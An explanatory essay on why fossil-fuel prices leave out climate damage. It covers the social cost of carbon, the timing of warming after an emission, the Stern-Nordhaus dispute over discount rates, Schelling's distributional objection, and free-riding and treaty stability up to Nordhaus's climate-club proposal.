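# Why societies discount distant climate harms: fossil fuels and the costs left out of their price

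## What the price of coal, oil and gas leaves out

Coal, oil and natural gas supply most of the world's energy. Burning them releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat in the atmosphere, and the warming damages crops, health and property. Buyers pay for extracting, processing and delivering the fuel, but in most of the world they pay nothing for the warming. Much of the damage will fall on people who are children now or not yet born. About a century ago, economists proposed taxing activities that cause this kind of harm. Governments have applied the idea to carbon dioxide late and mostly at low rates, and economists, psychologists, political scientists and historians disagree about why.

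An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the buyer and seller, so the price leaves it out. For example, smoke from a factory may dirty the washing in the street behind it. The price the factory pays for coal covers the miners' wages and the railway's charges but not the neighbours' extra laundry, so the factory burns more coal than it would if it had to pay for the laundry too.

In the early twentieth century the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed that the state should tax an activity that harms others by an amount equal to the harm. Drivers then make only the trips they value at more than the petrol plus the tax, and no official has to decide which trips are worth making. A government can also issue a limited number of permits to pollute and let firms trade them, so that the market sets the price. A carbon price is either a tax on each tonne of carbon dioxide or the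 price of a permit to emit it.

### The missing cost of a litre of petrol

To set the tax, a government needs a figure for the harm. For carbon dioxide, that figure is the social cost of carbon, the money value today of all the present and future damage from emitting one more tonne. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) gives a detailed official estimate. The agency projected population, income and emissions to 2300 and fed them into a climate model. It converted the extra warming into money using the average of three separate damage estimates, then discounted each year's damage to the year of the emission.

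A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 causes an estimated $190 of damage, in 2020 dollars, if the discount rate starts at 2 per cent. The discount rate is the yearly percentage that marks down a future cost to compare it with one today. The estimate falls to $120 at 2.5 per cent and rises to $340 at 1.5 per cent, which is why economists argue so hard about the rate. At the 2 per cent rate, the estimate rises to $230 for a tonne emitted in 2030 and $310 for one emitted in 2050.

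Burning a litre of petrol emits about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, according to Ritchie and Rosado (2026) in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?* At $190 a tonne, the missing cost is about 44 US cents a litre (0.0023 tonnes × $190). Ritchie and Rosado use rough pump prices of $0.82 a litre in the United States and $2 in the European Union, so 44 cents would be more than half the American price and a little over a fifth of the European one.

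Other estimates of the harm differ. Ritchie and Rosado cite a database of about 11,500 published estimates with a median of $103 a tonne, and a separate pooled estimate from the literature of $132. *Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025) explains that staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) use $85.

| Value of the harm per tonne | Where the value comes from | Missing cost per litre of petrol |
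|---|---|---|
| $85 | Black and colleagues | 20 cents |
| $103 | median of a database, in Ritchie and Rosado | 24 cents |
| $120 | EPA, 2.5 per cent discount rate | 28 cents |
| $132 | pooled estimate, in Ritchie and Rosado | 30 cents |
| $190 | EPA, 2 per cent | 44 cents |
| $340 | EPA, 1.5 per cent | 78 cents |

The estimates vary widely, and the EPA's are probably too low for the discount rates it chose. Its models leave out most of the effects of changing rainfall, damage from extreme weather, ocean acidification and the chance that the climate crosses a threshold and shifts abruptly, which amounts to counting those damages as zero.

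Coal's price leaves out the most climate damage relative to its supply cost, because coal is cheap to dig and emits a lot of carbon dioxide when burned. Even at the IMF's lower value, the damage from coal is about $8 per gigajoule, or 50 to 370 per cent of the supply cost, depending on the country. For natural gas it is $4.70 per gigajoule, or 10 to 100 per cent of the supply cost. For petrol it is roughly a quarter of the supply cost.

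### A pollutant that stays

Smoke and soot fall out of the air within days or weeks, but carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, meaning that it builds up. The harm therefore depends on the total emitted, not just on this year's emissions. A country that halves its emissions still adds to the total, but more slowly.

Carbon dioxide also mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. In Black and colleagues' figures for coal, the damage from local air pollution ranges from less than $3 per gigajoule in Australia or Canada to more than $15 in China, Türkiye or the United Kingdom, while the climate damage is close to $8 everywhere. A city that cleans up its smoke breathes the cleaner air itself, but a country that cuts its carbon dioxide shares the benefit with the whole world. Countries can therefore free-ride, benefiting from others' cuts without making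 their own.

Carbon dioxide also persists in the atmosphere. Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2020), in *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?*, compared the simplified carbon cycle models that climate scientists and economists use. In most of these models, between a sixth and a fifth of any emission stays in the air permanently.

### When the warming arrives

Many people who accept all of this still wrongly suppose that carbon dioxide from today's fuel will warm the planet only after several decades. Steven Chu, a former US energy secretary, once said that the damage done today "will not be seen for at least 50 years". Ricke and Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission*, quote his remark as an example of the misconception and admit that one of them had said something similar.

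To estimate how long warming takes to peak after carbon dioxide is emitted, Ricke and Caldeira simulated a single burst of 100 billion tonnes of carbon, about ten years' worth of fossil fuel emissions at recent rates. They combined 15 models of how the oceans and plants take up carbon dioxide, 20 estimates of how strongly the climate responds and 20 models of how slowly the oceans warm, to produce 6,000 simulations. In the median simulation, warming peaked at about 0.2°C, 10.1 years after the burst. In 90 per cent of simulations, it peaked between 6.6 and 30.7 years after. A century after the burst, 82 per cent of the peak warming remained in the median simulation.

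Extra carbon dioxide starts trapping heat at once, but at first the ocean absorbs much of that heat and holds the surface temperature down. As the upper ocean warms, it absorbs less heat and the surface warms further. Meanwhile, the ocean and plants remove some of the carbon dioxide, which weakens the heating. After about a decade these two effects roughly cancel, and the surface temperature stays nearly level for a very long time. Pieter Tans, a scientist at the US Earth System Research Laboratory, told the news organisation Climate Central (2014) that the result was "more like a step" than a peak.

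The belief that carbon dioxide takes a long time to warm the planet probably comes from model experiments that raise its concentration and hold it there. In these experiments, about half of the eventual warming arrives within a decade, and about a quarter takes more than a century. But the concentration stays constant only if people keep emitting, so later emissions cause part of the later warming.

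Warming also takes longer to peak after a larger burst. Zickfeld and Herrington (2015), in *The time lag between a carbon dioxide emission and maximum warming increases*, simulated larger bursts in a single, more detailed climate model. Warming peaked after 31 years with 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon and after 785 years with 5,000 billion. These results qualify the ten-year figure less than they seem to, because in the 1,000-billion-tonne run 93 per cent of the peak warming had arrived by year ten, and temperatures rose only slightly after that.

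Economists' models had also delayed the warming too long. Dietz and colleagues ran the 100-billion-tonne burst through six of them and compared the results with 256 combinations of climate science models. The science models warmed within about ten years. Of the three economic models that the US government had used to estimate the social cost of carbon, PAGE took 68 years to reach peak warming, FUND took 128 and the 2016 version of DICE took 180. The 2013 version of DICE had taken 55. Because discounting shrinks harms more the later they occur, these delays produced carbon prices that were too low and exaggerated the importance of the discount rate. The EPA's 2023 estimate uses a newer climate model, FaIR, which shares its basic structure with the science models in that comparison.

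The harm from burning fossil fuels starts soon and lasts a long time. If the median curve is right, about 70 per cent of the warming that a tonne of emissions causes in its first hundred years comes after year thirty, and the following century adds nearly as much again. A forty-year-old who burns a litre of petrol will probably live to see its warming reach full strength, but will miss most of the years in which it does damage.

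### What emitters pay now

The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and permit markets in force. They cover just over 29 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, up from around 28 per cent a year earlier, according to the World Bank's announcement of the report, *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). The headline's "nearly one third" depends on several large emerging economies completing the schemes they are now developing. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, double what it was a decade ago.

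That average covers only the emissions that carry a price. Across all emissions, the average price is about $6 a tonne, roughly 3 per cent of the EPA's central figure. Prices also vary widely. Ritchie and Rosado, who count only carbon dioxide, find that 71 per cent of emissions carry no price and less than 10 per cent are priced above $10 a tonne. Prices in most of Western Europe are between $65 and $90 and cover about 5 per cent of the world's emissions. Prices above $100, in Sweden, Norway, Uruguay and a few other countries, cover less than half of one per cent. China prices only about half of its emissions, at around $10 in some sectors.

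A full price on carbon would raise petrol prices only modestly. Ritchie and Rosado calculate that a price of $100 a tonne would add about 15 per cent to a litre that costs $1.50. Oil prices often swing by 10 to 15 per cent in an ordinary year.

Black and colleagues compare 25 countries, and in 12 of them taxes raise the price of petrol about 50 per cent or more above the cost of supply. They still judge petrol too cheap in all 25, because driving causes other harms besides climate damage. They estimate that traffic congestion alone adds more than 65 cents a litre to the full cost in several rich countries, compared with about 20 cents for the climate. Governments rarely tax coal much, and in 21 of the 25 countries it sells for less than half of what Black and colleagues consider its full cost.

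They estimate that fuel prices left out $6.7 trillion of costs worldwide in 2024, or 5.8 per cent of the world's output. They call this an "implicit subsidy", which newspapers often shorten to "subsidy", wrongly suggesting that governments hand the money over. The payments that keep the price of fuel below its cost of supply are counted separately, at $725 billion. The $6.7 trillion consists of estimated harm and the ordinary sales tax that a full price would have carried. Climate damage and deaths from local air pollution make up about three quarters of it, and congestion, road accidents and worn-out roads account for much of the rest.

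The total uses a lower value for deaths in poorer countries, so India's severe air pollution adds only a few dollars per gigajoule of coal. It also uses a carbon price of $85 a tonne. At the EPA's $190, the climate portion would more than double.

### Two kinds of discounting, and five explanations

People who say that societies "discount" climate damage can mean two things. They may mean that an analyst estimates the future harm, chooses a discount rate and calculates what the harm is worth today. At 2 per cent a year, $100 of damage fifty years away counts as about $37, and anyone who disagrees with that figure can dispute the rate. They may also mean that people ignore the harm altogether. A driver filling a tank, for example, is not usually applying a discount rate. The two are easy to confuse because both can lead to the same low carbon price.

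American regulators have at times left climate damage out of their calculations and at times counted only part of it. In 2008 a federal appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule because the Department of Transportation had put no value on cutting carbon dioxide, a value the court said "is certainly not zero". From 2017, under President Trump, agencies tried to count only damage inside the United States, and used discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. In May 2025 the second Trump administration told agencies to stop putting a money value on climate damage unless a statute plainly requires it, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. Clark (2025), the official who signed the order, cites "logical deficiencies" and "politicization" in the estimates as reasons in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing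 American Energy"*. Unlike a driver's inattention, this omission is deliberate, but it has the same effect on the agencies' calculations, since a harm with no money value counts for nothing at any discount rate.

Researchers have offered five main explanations for the low weight.

- Impatience: people care less about a harm simply because it comes later, and they vote and buy accordingly.
- Uncertainty and mistrust: people doubt that a sacrifice today will bring the promised benefit, either because the forecast might be wrong or because they do not trust the government that would collect the money.
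- No price, with free-riding: people may care a good deal about the future, but nobody charges them for the harm, and whoever holds back alone bears the whole cost for a sliver of the benefit.
- Organised opposition: the firms and workers who would lose from a carbon price know who they are and fight it, while those who would gain are scattered across the world or not yet born.
- A reasoned judgement: later generations will probably be richer than this one, so a dollar of damage will hurt them less, and a modest carbon price may be about right.

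Several of these can be true at once. Only the last treats the low weight given to distant harms as at least partly correct, and how far it can justify today's prices depends on how the discount rate is calculated.

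## Theory: how a discount rate shrinks a distant harm

Economists turn a future harm into a sum for today by running compound interest backwards. At 2 per cent a year, $100 grows to about $724 in a century, so $724 of damage a century from now counts as $100 today. For a harm of D dollars that arrives in t years, at a discount rate r, the formula is

present value = D ÷ (1 + r)^t

Because the formula compounds the rate every year, small differences in it become very large ones over a century.

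| Yearly rate | Who has used it | $1 million of damage in 100 years, valued today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | the British economist Nicholas Stern, in 2006 | $249,000 |
| 2% | the EPA, in 2023 | $138,000 |
| 3% | US agencies, from 2003 | $52,000 |
| 5.5% | the American economist William Nordhaus, in 2007 | $4,700 |

The top figure is about 53 times the bottom one, for the same damage. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, gives an example in which one percentage point changes the decision. Suppose that warming will do $100 trillion of damage in 100 years and that spending $10 trillion today would prevent it. At 2 per cent the damage counts as about $14 trillion today, so the spending is worthwhile. At 3 per cent it counts as only about $5 trillion, less than the cost of preventing it.

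### Building the rate

The usual way to choose r is the Ramsey rule, which carries the name of Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save. Later economists derived the formula from his model:

r = δ + ηg

Pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which welfare is discounted merely because it comes later. If δ is 1.5 per cent a year, the welfare of someone living 50 years from now counts for slightly less than half as much as the same welfare today, and that of someone living 300 years from now counts for about 1 per cent as much.

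The other part, ηg, reflects expected changes in consumption rather than impatience. Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and when η is 2 it is worth a quarter as much. At 2 per cent growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so with η at 1, a dollar of damage 35 years away counts for about half as much as one today, even if δ is zero. If people expected to get poorer, the term would turn negative and could make future damage count for more than present damage.

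Stern and Nordhaus put different numbers into this formula and started the best-known dispute in climate economics. Stern, in a review for the British government, recommended deep, early cuts in emissions. Nordhaus, who built the DICE model of the economy and the climate, recommended a slower start. He won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018 and died on 30 October 2026 (Yohe, 2026, *Remembering William D. Nordhaus*).

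| | δ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern (2006) | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus (2007) | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% |

Only about a third of the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates comes from δ, the rate at which they mark down the welfare of later generations. Raising δ from 0.1 to 1.5 percent adds 1.4 points to the discount rate, though people often remember this as the whole dispute. The other 2.7 points come from ηg, because Nordhaus assumed faster growth than Stern did and also that the value of an extra dollar falls faster as people get richer.

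Nordhaus, however, chose a combination of the three values that matched the returns he saw in markets, rather than defending each value separately. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he objected that Stern's case for drastic immediate action depended on a near-zero δ together with a particular η.

### Should later people count for less?

Ramsey called a positive δ "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". The philosopher John Rawls and the economists Arthur Pigou and Robert Solow also thought zero was the only defensible value. A burn hurts a child born in 2090 as much as a child born in 2020, and neither chose when to be born. Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent a year rather than zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, which implies a risk of roughly one in ten per century.

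The main objection to a zero δ is that it can require too much sacrifice from people alive today. The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that if investment always earns a positive return and there is no last generation, a zero δ can imply that each generation should keep putting off consumption for later ones. Kenneth Arrow found this convincing and accepted a positive δ. Critics reply that the result depends on an infinite future.

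Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, accepted Stern's δ but objected to his η. He calculated that the two values together imply that society should save 97.5 per cent of its output, although the calculation leaves out technical progress. He also compared a person living on $360 a year with one living on $36,000. With η at 1, a 1 per cent loss is equally bad for both, so taking $3.60 from the poorer person is as bad as taking $360 from the richer one. With η at 2, a 1 per cent loss to the poorer person is as bad as a 50 per cent loss to the richer one.

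Dasgupta favoured an η of 2 to 3. With Stern's δ and growth rate, an η of 3 gives a discount rate of 4 per cent (0.1 + 3 × 1.3). So someone who refuses to give future people's welfare less weight just because they live later can still get a fairly high rate.

Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, question whether all generations must be treated equally. They draw on an ethical tradition, going back to David Hume, in which people owe more to those close to them. On this view, just as parents put their own children before strangers, people may reasonably give less weight to more distant descendants. Beckerman and Hepburn think most of the world's public probably agrees. Their argument is better at justifying less help for distant people than at justifying harm to them. For example, a father may pay for his daughter's schooling and not for a stranger's,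 but he may not dump his rubbish in the stranger's garden.

### The return that people demand

Nordhaus and those who agree with him base the discount rate on how people behave. They argue that the returns people accept when they lend, borrow and invest show how they trade the present against the future, so an economist who sets a lower rate is overruling them. Nordhaus accused Stern of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire" by deciding for the whole world what it ought to value.

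Supporters of discounting also argue that a society could invest $10 trillion instead of spending it to prevent the $100 trillion of damage. At 3 per cent a year, the money would grow to more than $190 trillion in 100 years, enough to pay for the damage with about $90 trillion left over. By this argument, cutting emissions would leave future people poorer than investing would.

This argument works only if somebody sets up the fund and protects it for a century, and no such fund exists. No market sells safe assets that last as long as the warming does. If today's generation spends the $10 trillion on itself, its descendants suffer the damage without compensation. The argument is a good reason to compare ways of helping future generations, but it doesn't justify doing nothing.

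Market rates also mostly reflect people's plans for their own lifetimes. People not yet born can't take part in the market, and including them would probably lower the rate. Today's poor, who save little and need money urgently, are also mostly missing, and including them would raise it. Researchers also estimate discount rates from experiments and house prices, but those estimates too come only from people alive now.

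Economists who agree to follow the market still disagree about which market rate to use. In 2003 the US government adopted 3 per cent, the average return after inflation on ten-year Treasury bonds over the previous three decades. Returns later fell, which was the main justification for the 2 per cent rate used in the EPA's 2023 estimate. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) also uses a safe return of 2 per cent, but its discount rate starts at 4.5 per cent.

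The difference comes from risk. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that spending on cutting emissions, like shares, pays off best when the economy does well, so investors should demand some of the extra return they demand from shares. They put that extra return at 5 per cent and assume investors should demand half of it, which adds 2.5 percentage points to the discount rate. If cutting emissions paid off best when the economy did badly, it would act as insurance, and the adjustment would lower the rate. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the evidence for using one half is thin.

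In *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2* (2014), Stern argues that many economists apply standard discounting wrongly, partly because they pay too little attention to how large the damage could be. The Ramsey rule works best for small projects, which don't change the growth rate. Severe warming would slow or even reverse growth, but a discount rate based on 2 per cent growth excludes that possibility.

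### An uncertain rate

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, doubted Stern's low rate but thought economists were far too sure of their own rates. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he stresses how little anyone knows about which interest rate to use. He had already shown that this uncertainty matters much more for the far future than for the near future.

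Suppose the right discount rate is either 1 per cent or 7 per cent, with an even chance of each. At 1 per cent, $1 million of damage in 100 years counts as about $370,000 today. At 7 per cent, it counts as about $1,150. The average is about $185,000, which is what a single rate of 1.7 per cent would give. The midpoint of the two rates, 4 per cent, would give only about $20,000.

| Years until the damage | Single rate with the same effect |
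|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 1.4% |

The equivalent rate falls with time because the 7 per cent case soon adds almost nothing to the average, leaving only the 1 per cent case. This result depends on the true rate staying at one value. If it switched at random between 1 and 7 per cent every year, the high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the equivalent rate would be about 3.9 per cent for any length of time.

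Christian Gollier, a Belgian economist, noticed that averaging future values instead gives the opposite answer. A dollar invested for 100 years grows to $2.70 at 1 per cent and to $868 at 7 per cent, and the average of the two amounts corresponds to a rate of about 6.3 per cent. In 2010 Gollier and Weitzman showed that the two methods agree once people adjust their saving and allow for risk, and that the long-run rate falls towards its lowest possible value. Barrage and Nordhaus now let their rate decline over time for a similar reason.

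In surveys, experts disagree less about discount rates than the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus suggests. For *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked more than 200 experts what risk-free rate governments should use for long-term public projects. The median answer was 2 per cent, and more than three quarters found that rate acceptable. Most did not use the simple Ramsey rule to reach their answer. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) compared the two groups and reached the conclusion stated in the title. Because the 2 per cent is a risk-free rate, an expert could accept it and still add an allowance for risk, as Barrage and Nordhaus do.

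Some economists would rather plan for disagreement about the discount rate than settle it. In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, Manski (2026) describes work he did with Stephen DeCanio and Alan Sanstad in 2022. They assumed that the right rate lies in the range economists have used, without saying which values are more likely, and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy would have.

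In the $10 trillion example, if the right rate is 5.5 per cent, the damage counts as only about $0.5 trillion, and a society that spent the $10 trillion has wasted about $9.5 trillion. If the right rate is 1.4 per cent, the damage counts as about $25 trillion, and a society that did nothing has lost about $15 trillion. Spending therefore has the smaller maximum regret. The regret from spending can never exceed the $10 trillion cost, but the regret from doing nothing keeps rising as the rate falls, so the result depends heavily on the lowest rate that anyone will take seriously.

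*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to 100 versions of climate-economy models, which differ in growth, climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming, but not in the discount rate. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net emissions by 2050, nearly 30 years earlier than the policy that does best on average when all the models are treated as equally likely. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little.

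### Schelling's objection: rich and poor

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote the chapter on welfare and policy in a 1983 national report on carbon dioxide, thought the debate over time preference missed the main point. Rich countries have produced most of the emissions, and poor countries will suffer most of the damage. If rich countries pay to cut emissions now, most of the benefit goes to the descendants of people who are poor today, who will probably be richer than their grandparents. Schelling also pointed out that people in the future will probably be better off than those who pay now, and he called transferring income to them "an unaccustomed direction for redistributing income".

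Tol (2026) argues in *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling* that economists have cited Schelling's papers mostly for their remarks on discounting and ignored the harder questions in them. One of these questions is now known as the Schelling Paradox. Rich countries give little aid and work hard to keep poor migrants out, yet advocates of strict climate policy express great concern for the grandchildren of those same people.

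Suppose the payer lives on $50,000 a year and people in the poor country live on $3,000. With η at 1, a dollar is worth almost 17 times as much to the poor person as to the payer. If incomes in the poor country grow by 2.5 per cent a year, people there will live on about $10,300 in 50 years, and a dollar will then be worth nearly five times as much to them as to the payer. Concern for the poor therefore justifies paying to prevent damage 50 years from now, though this does not show up in a Ramsey rule that uses average world growth. But the case for helping people who are poor today is more than three times as strong.

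Tol rejects four replies. One is that climate change is in the news every day and poverty is not, which Tol says may explain people's attitudes but cannot justify a policy. Another is that the unborn cannot defend themselves. Tol answers that protecting a child at the mother's expense does the child no good. A third is that warming is irreversible, and Tol answers that poverty traps are too.

The fourth reply is that rich countries do harm when they emit carbon dioxide, whereas they only withhold help when they fail to relieve poverty. Tol answers that this depends on how one looks at it, since failing to cut emissions is also an omission and stopping migrants at a border is something governments actively do. The point about borders is fair, but it does not defeat the reply. The Cato Institute's analysts ask whether Mexico could build factories that polluted Texas and refuse to pay because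 Texans are richer. Most people would say no. People who cause harm generally owe something for it, whatever else they owe to the poor.

Schelling also asked whether aid would protect poor countries from warming better than cutting emissions would, a question known as the Schelling Conjecture. Tol and other economists have tested this with a simple model and found that a dollar of aid reduces the damage more than a dollar of emission cuts in some countries and circumstances but not in others. Their model treats aid as cash, which leaves out the most successful kinds. Early warnings and storm shelters have cut the death toll from a major storm or flood in Bangladesh from hundreds of thousands to hundreds. Malaria deaths in Africa have halved, and Tol gives much of the credit to bed nets. Foreign donors paid for a substantial part of both programmes.

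But the shelters did not protect Bangladesh's houses and crops. Donors also backed the Great Green Wall, a belt of trees meant to stop the desert spreading in Africa, but much of the money never arrived or was wasted. Aid does not remove the carbon dioxide from the air either.

Schelling also expected poor countries to become less vulnerable as their economies grow, because people move out of farming and governments can afford better protection. DICE leaves this out, and so does GIVE, one of the models behind the EPA's 2023 figure. Tol estimates that the social cost of carbon would be about $34 lower per tonne of carbon dioxide ($126 per tonne of carbon) if vulnerability falls with growth, and about $16 higher if it rises. Tol and Yohe (2006) had already objected that Stern held vulnerability constant for two centuries or more.

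Tol says that Nordhaus once gave a technical reason for keeping vulnerability constant. If growth both raised emissions and protected people, the model might have several best answers instead of one. Tol reran a version of DICE with falling vulnerability and still found a single best answer.

Other economists think that growth makes societies more vulnerable. The same rise in sea level costs more in a richer Miami because there is more to protect. People may also value nature more as they get richer and as less of it remains. Poor countries have clearly become better at keeping people alive in disasters, but they may not have become better at protecting property, and it may not be possible to protect coral reefs at all.

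### The official American figure

The US government's social cost of carbon has changed with each recent president. Under Barack Obama it was $42 for a tonne emitted in 2020. Donald Trump's first administration counted only domestic harm and used higher discount rates, which cut the figure to $7 or less. The Biden administration returned to the older method in 2021 and got $51 at a 3 per cent discount rate. In 2023 the EPA raised the figure to $190, using a 2 per cent rate.

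Rennert, Errickson and colleagues built the GIVE model and, in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022), estimated that cost at $185 a tonne with a 2 per cent discount rate, with a 5 to 95 per cent range of $44 to $413. The Cato Institute's analysts ran GIVE again and got $183 at 2 per cent and $78 at 3 per cent. At the old 3 per cent rate, better science and newer projections raised the figure from $51 to $78, and lowering the rate to 2 per cent added about another $105. Across other plausible values of δ and η, the figure ranged from $39 to $279.

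Economics cannot determine the right discount rate, but it can rule some rates out by showing what they imply. At 7 per cent, one of the rates that Trump's officials used, preventing one death today would count for as much as preventing about 750,000 deaths 200 years from now. Few people would accept that if an official said so openly.

In early 2026, after the 2025 order against pricing climate damage, the government also lost its legal basis for climate rules under the Clean Air Act, as Manski notes. That basis was the EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which the agency had proposed to withdraw. The EPA's $190 figure therefore has almost no official use left.

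### What a high rate leaves unexplained

Barrage and Nordhaus calculated the social cost of carbon for 2020 with the newest version of DICE, at several constant discount rates.

| Discount rate | Social cost of carbon, per tonne of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| 1% | $485 |
| 2% | $176 |
| 3% | $87 |
| 4% | $49 |
| 5% | $32 |

Even at a 5 per cent discount rate, the estimated damage is more than five times the world's average carbon price of about $6. Raising the rate from 4 to 5 per cent lowers the estimate by about a third, and each further point lowers it by a smaller share, so the rate would have to be above about 9 per cent to bring the estimate down to $6. Under the policy that Barrage and Nordhaus prefer, with a discount rate that starts at 4.5 per cent, the world carbon price reaches $115 by 2050.

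A high discount rate combined with falling vulnerability could lower the estimate further. But DICE also leaves out things that would raise it. The model assumes that 3°C of warming would cost 3.1 per cent of the world's output. When Barrage and Nordhaus use an alternative estimate of 9 per cent, the social cost of carbon rises from $50 to $124. So discounting can justify a low carbon price, but it is hard to see how it could justify the current lack of any price on most emissions.

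A discount rate also cannot explain why Sweden charges more than $100 for a tonne of carbon dioxide while most countries charge nothing, unless Swedes discount the future far less than other people do. And it cannot explain why governments also leave much of the harm from coal smoke out of coal's price, since that harm occurs within a few years and often in the same city.

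## Theory: why patient people may still leave the harm unpriced

A government could count a harm in 2090 as fully as a harm today and still have little reason to charge for it. Most of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide falls outside the country that emits it, and much of it comes after the people who burned the fuel have died, so even patient people have less incentive to pay for it.

### A country's own share

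If a tonne of emissions does $200 of damage worldwide and a country bears a tenth of it, preventing that tonne is worth $20 to the country. The country gains from any cut that costs less than $20 a tonne and loses on any cut that costs more, so the carbon price that serves it best is $20 a tonne.

In a world of ten such countries, each able to make a cut costing $60 a tonne, a country that cuts alone pays $60, avoids $20 of damage and ends up $40 worse off. If all ten cut, each pays $60 and avoids $200 of damage, a gain of $140. Yet whatever the other nine do, each country saves $40 by skipping its own cut. A lower discount rate does not remove the problem. If it doubles the damage estimate to $400, the price that best serves each country's own interest doubles to $40, which is still a tenth of the harm.

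In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) worked this out for economies of unequal size. If damage is proportional to output, the carbon price that is best for each country is its share of world output times the social cost of carbon. Given the actual sizes of the world's economies, the average price is about 12 per cent of the efficient one. That is $23 a tonne if the social cost of carbon is $190, as the EPA estimates, or $6 if it is $50, as Barrage and Nordhaus estimate. The lower figure is about the same as today's world average. Nordhaus thought this simple model roughly described climate policy in 2015.

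Free-riding can explain why few countries charge the full cost, but it cannot explain why some charge far more than their own share and others far less. The United States bears about a sixth of the damage in Nordhaus's figures, which would justify a price of roughly $30 at the EPA's estimate, but it has no national carbon price. Sweden produces less than 1 per cent of the world's output, so its own interest would justify less than $2, but it charges more than $100.

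### Treaties that must enforce themselves

Countries could remedy this with a treaty in which each agrees to charge $200, but no court or police force can make a country join, and a member can usually withdraw. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that the treaties that would survive under those conditions can do little when many countries share the resource.

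The ten-country example shows why. Suppose each country cuts a million tonnes for every $20 of carbon price, starting with the cheapest cuts, and treaty members set the price that is best for them as a group. A two-member treaty charges $40, a three-member treaty $60, and so on. Countries outside the treaty keep charging $20. Their cuts help a country equally whether it stays in the treaty or leaves, so the table omits those cuts.

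| Members | Price they charge | Yearly gain to a country that stays | Yearly gain if it leaves and the rest adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $40 | $40 million | $30 million |
| 3 | $60 | $90 million | $90 million |
| 4 | $80 | $160 million | $190 million |
| 10 | $200 | $1,000 million | $1,630 million |

Each country gains $1,000 million a year under a treaty of all ten, compared with $190 million if each acts alone. But a country that leaves the treaty gets $1,630 million, because it still benefits from the other nine countries' cuts and pays for almost none of its own. The incentive to leave grows with membership, since a larger treaty sets a higher price. Only treaties of two or three countries are stable, and Nordhaus shows that in this kind of model this is true regardless of the number of countries or the severity of the damage. Ten equal countries would form five pairs and charge $40.

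Members could threaten to stop cutting emissions if anyone cheats. Barrett examined this too, in a model where countries meet repeatedly. But members who carry out the threat suffer the extra warming themselves, so after someone cheats they would rather forgive and renegotiate. Most treaties either stay small or attract everyone by asking for very little, which Nordhaus calls the "small coalition paradox".

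Dividing up the effort also makes agreements unstable. Nordhaus imagines three regions that share a gain of 300 equally, 100 each, under majority rule. Two regions can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, and any new deal can be broken in the same way. Nordhaus therefore prefers that countries negotiate one common carbon price instead of a separate emissions limit for each country.

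### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus's solution is a climate club that makes staying out expensive. Members would each charge at least an agreed carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In one example, the other rich countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, the United States would be about $8 billion a year better off staying out, but with a 4 per cent tariff it would be about $44 billion better off joining. Much of the difference comes from what the United States would gain by taxing imports from the remaining non-members.

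He then ran a model of 15 regions with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. No region joined at a zero tariff. At a price of $25, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 per cent tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not persuade every region to join, because many preferred paying the tariff to paying for the cuts.

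A club with a $50 price would have reduced emissions by about 36 per cent if everyone joined, and a $100 price by 72 per cent. But the club works best at prices well below the EPA's estimate of the harm. The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs, which is hard to believe of large trading countries. Nordhaus wanted new trade law to forbid retaliation, but countries would have to agree to that law as well. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agreed that a treaty must enforce participation but doubted that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate. He suggested separate, linked agreements for individual gases.

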